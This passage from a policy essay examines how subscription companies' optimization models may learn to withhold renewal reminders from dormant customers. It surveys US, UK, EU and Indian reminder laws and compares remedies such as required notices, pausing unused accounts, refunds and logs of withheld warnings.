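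Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. That could include a chatbot's half-truth about a sponsored flight, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that simply doesn't mention a cheaper one. The threshold of significant harm would also exclude many cases, since an unwanted charge of $15 a month does few people that much harm. The article separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That could matter if a system learned to withhold warnings from people who are ill or in debt and their losses were large enough.

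### Who knew, when a model chose?

The FTC's two tests and Article 7 don't require proof that a company meant to harm anyone. Knowledge still matters for fraud, including securities fraud, and for some penalties. It can also determine when a duty to warn begins, as it did for International Harvester.

In that case, investigators could read accident reports, test results, the bulletin to dealers and the engineers' 1964 assessment. A video service whose software has learned not to message dormant users may have no such documents. Its billing records show when a subscriber will next be charged, its usage records show that she has stopped watching, and its model has predicted that a message would make her more likely to leave. Perhaps no employee has ever put these three pieces of information together.

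The model's prediction is the best evidence of the three because it is a record, made before the charge, that this customer would probably cancel if sent a message. But someone who merely dislikes marketing email can get the same score. To prove that the company knew this customer had probably forgotten the charge, an investigator would need more evidence, such as a report, read by a manager, that broke down the trial results by last login.

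A court could instead look at what the programmers knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake, the majority examined the state of mind of the person who wrote its program. This makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, since its author chose them. But the author of a learning system chooses only the reward and the data, and can honestly say that she never expected it to stop writing to dormant subscribers. If courts looked only at her knowledge, a company would face less risk of liability the less its staff understood its system.

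Holding companies to a standard of what they should have known avoids rewarding ignorance. The original complaint against International Harvester alleged that the company "knew or should have known" of the danger. For a subscription service, the standard could include anything a simple query of its records would reveal, such as how many people it had charged after a year of inactivity without reminding them. Courts would still have to decide how often a careful company runs such a query and how much it must do to understand a model's choices.

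The simplest solution is to tell the company. Once a regulator, an auditor or a customer has sent it a letter with the figures, someone there has to decide whether to stay silent, and the letter fixes the date from which the company knew. The letter doesn't help with losses before that date, which may be most of them.

Regulators can also give companies a reason to look for hazards themselves. When the FTC decided not to issue an order covering International Harvester's other equipment, one reason it gave was that the company had been collecting accident reports since 1972 to spot new hazards. A regulator could give similar credit to a company that checks which customers its software has stopped warning, as long as the company then resumes the warnings.

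## Duties to warn and other remedies

Legislators can require a company to send a warning that it has no financial reason to send. But most recent subscription laws are better known for requiring that cancelling be as easy as signing up, and press coverage often calls all of them "click to cancel" laws. Easy cancellation removes obstacles for users who try to cancel, but only a reminder addresses a company's failure to warn users.

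The Department for Business and Trade's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (2023), an assessment of the UK's subscription law, put British spending on unwanted subscriptions at about £1.6 billion a year. Of this, £573 million came from people who forgot to cancel and £382 million from people who found cancelling too difficult. The rest came from people who remembered but did nothing. The estimates rely on surveys, which probably understate forgetting, because someone who has completely forgotten a subscription won't report it.

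### Reminder laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal rule requiring renewal reminders. The FTC's existing 1973 rule on negative options covers only "prenotification" plans, such as book clubs that announce each month's book and send it unless the member declines. These plans are the one kind of negative option in which the seller already contacts the customer before each charge.

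In 2023 the FTC proposed a much broader rule, which included an annual reminder for subscriptions that don't involve physical goods. It dropped the reminder from the final version in October 2024 but kept most of the rest, with penalties of up to $51,744 per violation, according to Perkins Coie's *FTC Finalizes “Click To Cancel” Rule* (2024). Three trade groups challenged the rule in court, objecting in their petition that it covered "all companies in all industries" (IAB, 2024).

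A federal appeals court annulled the FTC's negative option rule in July 2025 on procedural grounds, which restored the 1973 version, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. Customers lost new cancellation rights, but the final rule had never included a reminder.

The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on March 11, 2026. It published a notice with no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). The agency can still sue under an older statute on online subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). That statute requires clear terms, consent and a simple way to cancel, but it doesn't require reminders.

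Some states go further. California requires an annual reminder for contracts that customers enter, amend or extend on or after July 1, 2025, as Freshfields notes. The requirement covers monthly subscriptions, which many reminder laws leave out.

New York City's rule took effect on October 1, 2026. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires easy cancellation for every subscription the rule covers, but it requires reminders only for contracts with a first paid term of at least a year that renew for at least six months, and for free trials longer than a month. The rule would not require a reminder for the dormant subscriber who pays $15 a month for video, someone whose annual plan continues month by month, or someone whose free trial lasts exactly one month.

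A company that breaks the rule must repay customers what it charged them after their first attempt to cancel. Customers who never got a required reminder usually have not tried to cancel, so they get nothing under this formula. The city can also fine the company $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500 for a third.

### Britain's six-month reminder

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires companies to send subscribers a reminder roughly every six months, and another before the first payment after a free or discounted trial. If the renewal commits the customer for 12 months or more, the company must also send an earlier notice.

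These duties are not yet in force. In April 2026 the government expected them to start in spring 2027, but in August the Prime Minister's Office brought the date forward to January in *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living* (2026). The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* give the date as January 1, 2027, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* reports that the regulations were still a draft on December 5 and that they do not cover utilities, financial services or telecoms.

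The biggest gap is that the regulations apply only to new contracts. The UK government's *Government response to consultation* (2026) estimates that 9.7 million of the country's 155 million active subscriptions are unwanted. The people paying for them will not gain the right to a reminder just because their contracts renew after January.

The British plan is stronger than New York City's on compensation. A customer can cancel if the company breaks certain duties, including the duty to send a reminder. If she shows that the breach cost her one payment, the law will presume, with some safeguards for the company, that the company owes her all later payments until she cancels. She won't have to prove any loss for certain listed breaches.

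That would remove much of the difficulty of proving that she would have acted on a warning. If unsent reminders are on the list, the video service in the $160,000 example could owe refunds to all 20,000 dormant users, even though it was trying to keep the payments of only 2,000. But each user would still have to notice the charges and claim a refund.

### How much would British reminders save?

The Department for Business and Trade had no trial of a renewal reminder, so it used a result from the energy market. There, three communications, including a letter with the customer's own supplier's branding, had raised the share of people switching from 3% to 27%. The department divided the 24-point increase by three and assumed that one reminder would lead 8% of forgetful subscribers to cancel. On that assumption, reminders would save customers £47 million of the £573 million a year.

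Switching energy supplier differs from cancelling a subscription, and a third letter may be more or less effective than the first. Among Suntasia customers who had to act in order to cancel, the court's letter led 37% to do so. The same response rate here would imply savings of £212 million. But that letter told people about a fraud case, so this estimate may be too high by as much as the energy-based estimate is too low.

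The department estimated that easier cancellation would save between £66 million and £286 million a year. Reminders and easier cancellation also make each other more useful. The department assumed that 21% of forgetful subscribers would read the reminder, try to cancel and fail, and that this group pays £122 million a year. It also assumed that easier cancellation would resolve 17% to 75% of these difficulties. On those assumptions, easier cancellation would add £21 million to £92 million a year to the reminder's benefit.

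Setting up reminders would cost British businesses a one-time total of £68 million to £135 million. The cost to a single company is small. The department used medians of £500 for small and medium businesses and £2,950 for large ones, based on 25 interviews described in YouGov's *Consumer subscriptions regulatory reform proposals*. The interviewees were mostly making educated guesses. In May 2023, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill IA* rated the assessment of the whole bill "not fit for purpose", which is another reason to treat these figures as rough.

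Companies may raise prices to recover the lost revenue. The department acknowledged this but did not estimate the effect. The government expects all the new subscription rules together to save customers £400 million a year, or about 1.5% of the £26 billion they spend. If companies recovered all of that through higher prices, someone who spends the average £500 a year would pay about £8 more. An attentive customer could fairly object, since she would lose the subsidy she gets from forgetful ones. But for someone with one unwanted subscription, cancelling it saves an average of £14 a month.

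### The Consumer Duty

Financial services fall outside the British subscription rules, but since July 2023 the FCA's broader Consumer Duty has required financial companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, communicate in a way customers can understand, offer fair value and monitor the results. Under the FCA's guidance, a company can cause harm by omission as well as by action.

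Since July 2024, the UK's Consumer Duty has also covered products that companies no longer sell, such as an old savings account. A British bank with two savings accounts like Capital One's would have to explain how the old one was fair value. In 2023, the FCA found that nine large savings providers had passed on an average of only 28% of recent central bank rate rises to easy-access savers, and it told banks to justify their lowest rates.

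The Duty is broad enough to cover warnings that no legislator thought of, but its breadth also leaves room for argument. A company can explain at length why its lowest rate is fair and leave the rate unchanged. Customers can't sue under the Duty itself, so enforcement depends largely on whether the FCA challenges such explanations. The Duty's effect on savings rates is hard to measure because the central bank was raising rates during the same period.

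### Europe and India

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and subscription problems, among other things. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so it won't produce a binding duty to warn soon. Since June 2026, EU law has required a button for withdrawing from many online contracts, which makes leaving easier but doesn't remind anyone.

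In India, the bank that issued a card must notify the customer at least 24 hours before a recurring charge and let her stop it, under Reserve Bank of India rules that took full effect in October 2021. Some automatic top-ups, such as those for road tolls, are exempt. The bank loses little if the customer cancels, so it has much less reason than the subscription company to write an ineffective notice. The bank must send a notice before every covered charge, however long ago the customer subscribed.

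It's hard to say how many Indians have cancelled because of the notice. When the rules took effect, many recurring payments failed because banks and merchants hadn't connected their systems. Comparing renewals before and after would therefore mix failed payments with deliberate cancellations.

| Place | Monthly subscription | Annual subscription | Free trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | None | None | None |
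| California | Once a year | Once a year, and 15 to 45 days before renewal | 3 to 21 days before it ends, if longer than 31 days |
| New York City | None | 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline, if it renews for at least six months | 3 to 21 days before the cancellation deadline, if longer than a month |
| UK, new contracts under the draft rules | About every six months | Two notices before an annual renewal | Before the first full payment |
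| India, recurring card payments | At least 24 hours before each charge | At least 24 hours before each charge | At least 24 hours before the charge |

### Five remedies

Requiring a reminder is only one remedy when a company profits from not warning its customers. Other remedies protect customers who ignore the reminder, reduce what the company gains by staying silent, or let an auditor see when it has stayed silent.

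| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | How a company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reminder | The optimizer no longer decides who gets a warning | Setting it up, and customers' attention | Turn it into a sales pitch, or send it when few people will read it |
| Pausing unused accounts | Customers no longer have to notice the charge | Interruptions for people who wanted to stay | Count trivial activity as use |
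| Refunds for unused periods | The company can't keep the money | Lost revenue and perhaps higher prices | Make customers claim the refund |
| Equal rates for old and new customers | The company gains nothing from hiding a better rate | Less generous offers to new customers | Sell new customers a slightly different product |
| A log of withheld warnings | Auditors can see who got no warning | Storage and privacy risks | Never write the warning |

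### How a company could weaken a required message

When a message is required, the optimizer can no longer omit it, but the company may still choose the wording and timing. The original British bill specified a window of 10 to 14 working days before the last cancellation date, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). The Act instead lets the company choose any period that is reasonable for telling the customer about the payment and giving her time to cancel.

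The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also requires the renewal information to be more prominent than anything else sent with it. Taylor Wessing reads this as allowing marketing in the same message. The government considered requiring the renewal information to come first but dropped the idea because it thought the prominence rule would achieve the same result. It still plans to require the notice's purpose to be immediately apparent, which should rule out a subject line such as "See what's new this month".

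A company that tests its messages can profit from even small freedoms in how it words and times a required notice. In the earlier example, a plain reminder costs the company $160,000 by raising cancellations among the 20,000 dormant users from 2% to 12%. Suppose the company tries twenty legal versions and finds one that raises cancellations only to 6%, perhaps because it arrives late on a Friday and opens with a list of new films. That version costs the company $64,000, so it keeps the other $96,000 while still sending every required notice.

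A regulator could prevent a company from weakening a required notice to dormant users by fixing its subject line, text and sending time. However, fixed wording can become outdated and may suit a newspaper subscription better than a meal kit. Alternatively, the company could write its own notice but send a standard one to a random group of dormant users. If 12% cancel after the standard notice and 6% after the company's, a test with about 350 users in each group would usually detect the difference. The regulator could then require the standard version.

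Companies can also avoid a duty to remind customers by changing the contract. New York City's duty doesn't cover an eleven-month plan or a one-month trial. Britain's six-month rule is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on the length of the contract.

### Do people stop reading warnings?

The usual objection to reminders is that people who get too many will ignore them all. The best numbers on this come from other fields. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Some of those overrides were right, because the alert didn't matter for that patient.

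People seem more likely to ignore warnings when they receive them repeatedly. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

People heed some warnings even when they see them often. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms, but only 23% of warnings about malicious software. Firefox users clicked past 33% and 7%, respectively. Whether people heed a warning therefore depends on its design and reliability as well as on how many warnings they see.

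Doctors may see dozens of alerts in a day. By comparison, the average person in Britain has about three subscriptions, and if all three were monthly, a rule requiring notices every six months would produce around six a year. Requiring a notice before every charge, as India does, would produce 36. Six emails a year are unlikely to overwhelm anyone, especially since British bank customers mostly welcomed more urgent texts about overdrafts. But a customer who uses all three services and gets 36 emails might well stop opening them, and then miss the one that matters a year later.

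A sensible compromise would be to notify every customer once or twice a year and send extra notices to those who have stopped using the service. The company's uplift model could help choose who gets the extra notices, since the "sleeping dogs" the company now skips (customers who are more likely to cancel if contacted) include many of the people who most need a warning. Other sleeping dogs dislike marketing, so the notices should contain none.

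### Pausing accounts that nobody uses

Some people will ignore even a good reminder. A default that stops charging an unused account protects them too, as the difference between Suntasia's two groups of customers suggests. It is most valuable to those who forget the longest.

Suppose a company has to stop charging customers after six months without use. A forgetful customer who pays $10 a month and has a 10% chance of reconsidering at each renewal would lose an average of $42 instead of $90. With a 5% chance, she would lose an average of $50 instead of $190.

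The main objection to automatic cancellation is that some customers want a service they rarely use. Someone with online backup may not log in for years, and would be furious to lose her files because of it. An alarm system or an insurance policy is useful even when nothing happens. For these products, inactivity is weak evidence that the customer wants to leave, so a reminder is safer than cancelling automatically.

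Pausing a video or music subscription would do little damage. The company could stop charging, keep the customer's profile and resume charging when she next presses play, as long as it first tells her that this will restart payments. Netflix's policy similarly protected people who came back, but it applied only after a much longer period of disuse.

A company could evade the rule by defining use broadly. If opening an email or letting the app refresh in the background counts as activity, an account may never become dormant. The optimizer could learn to send a tempting notification in the fifth month, because one tap would bring in another six months of payments. The rule should therefore count only use of what the customer pays for, such as watching a film or reading an article.

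The British government considered a related default, in which a subscription would end after a trial unless the customer agreed to continue. It instead chose a package with reminders and a second chance to cancel, which cause fewer interruptions but require customers to do more.

### Removing the profit

Refunds target the company's financial incentive not to warn users. If a company had to refund every payment for a month in which a subscriber didn't use the service, it would earn nothing when she forgot about her subscription.

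A partial refund helps the customer but may not change the company's behaviour. In the $160,000 example, refunding half of the payments would cut the cost of a reminder from $8 per dormant user to $4. The reminder would still lose money, so the optimizer would still skip it. A full refund would remove the loss, but the company would still gain nothing from sending the reminder, and a customer who gets all the money back would hardly need one.

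Britain's new rules include a narrower refund. Customers will have 14 days to cancel after a trial becomes a paid contract or a contract renews for 12 months or more, but not after an ordinary monthly renewal. A customer who cancels a £120 annual renewal on the last day will pay for two weeks and get back about £115. The charge on her card statement works as a late reminder, since she can still act on it.

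Businesses warned that customers would "binge and cancel", watching a whole series in a few days and then asking for most of their money back. The government was not persuaded that the risk was substantial after a renewal, and it kept refunds proportionate to time. The concern would be stronger for refunds at the start of a contract, when a new customer has everything left to watch, but Britain lets customers waive the right to that initial refund for digital content.

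Someone who hasn't noticed a charge won't ask for a refund. Automatic refunds to the card solve this problem, but credit towards future months does not, because a dormant subscriber is unlikely to use it.

For savings and insurance, where customers lose by staying on worse terms, giving new and existing customers equal rates works better than refunds. Since January 2022 the FCA has banned home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. When it announced the rule, it forecast that customers would save £4.2 billion over ten years. New customers lose some of their discounts, and attentive subscribers might object to reminders for the same reason.

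Such a rule depends on what counts as an equivalent customer and product. A rule that compared rates only within one account would have missed the rate gap between Capital One's two accounts. A regulator should compare what the products do and look closely when a company stops selling one product and launches another much like it.

### Recording warnings that were not sent

None of these remedies is easy to enforce if nobody can tell who got a warning. A law could require companies to log the messages their systems evaluated and withheld, with the reason and the model's prediction. New York City's rule does not require this. There is no direct evidence on how well such a log would work, but outside researchers have had difficulty getting data from platforms, which suggests that auditors would need a clear right to read it.

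Storing the log would be cheap. A service with four million monthly subscribers makes 48 million charges a year. At 100 bytes each, a year's entries would take up about five gigabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the log would record when people last used a service. The company could replace names with codes and delete each entry after a few years.

The company's log should list charges rather than withheld messages, because a log of withheld messages would leave out any reminder that nobody wrote. For each charge, the company would record when the customer last used the service and when, if ever, it last warned her that the charge was coming. An auditor could then count the customers who paid for a year without using the service or getting a warning.
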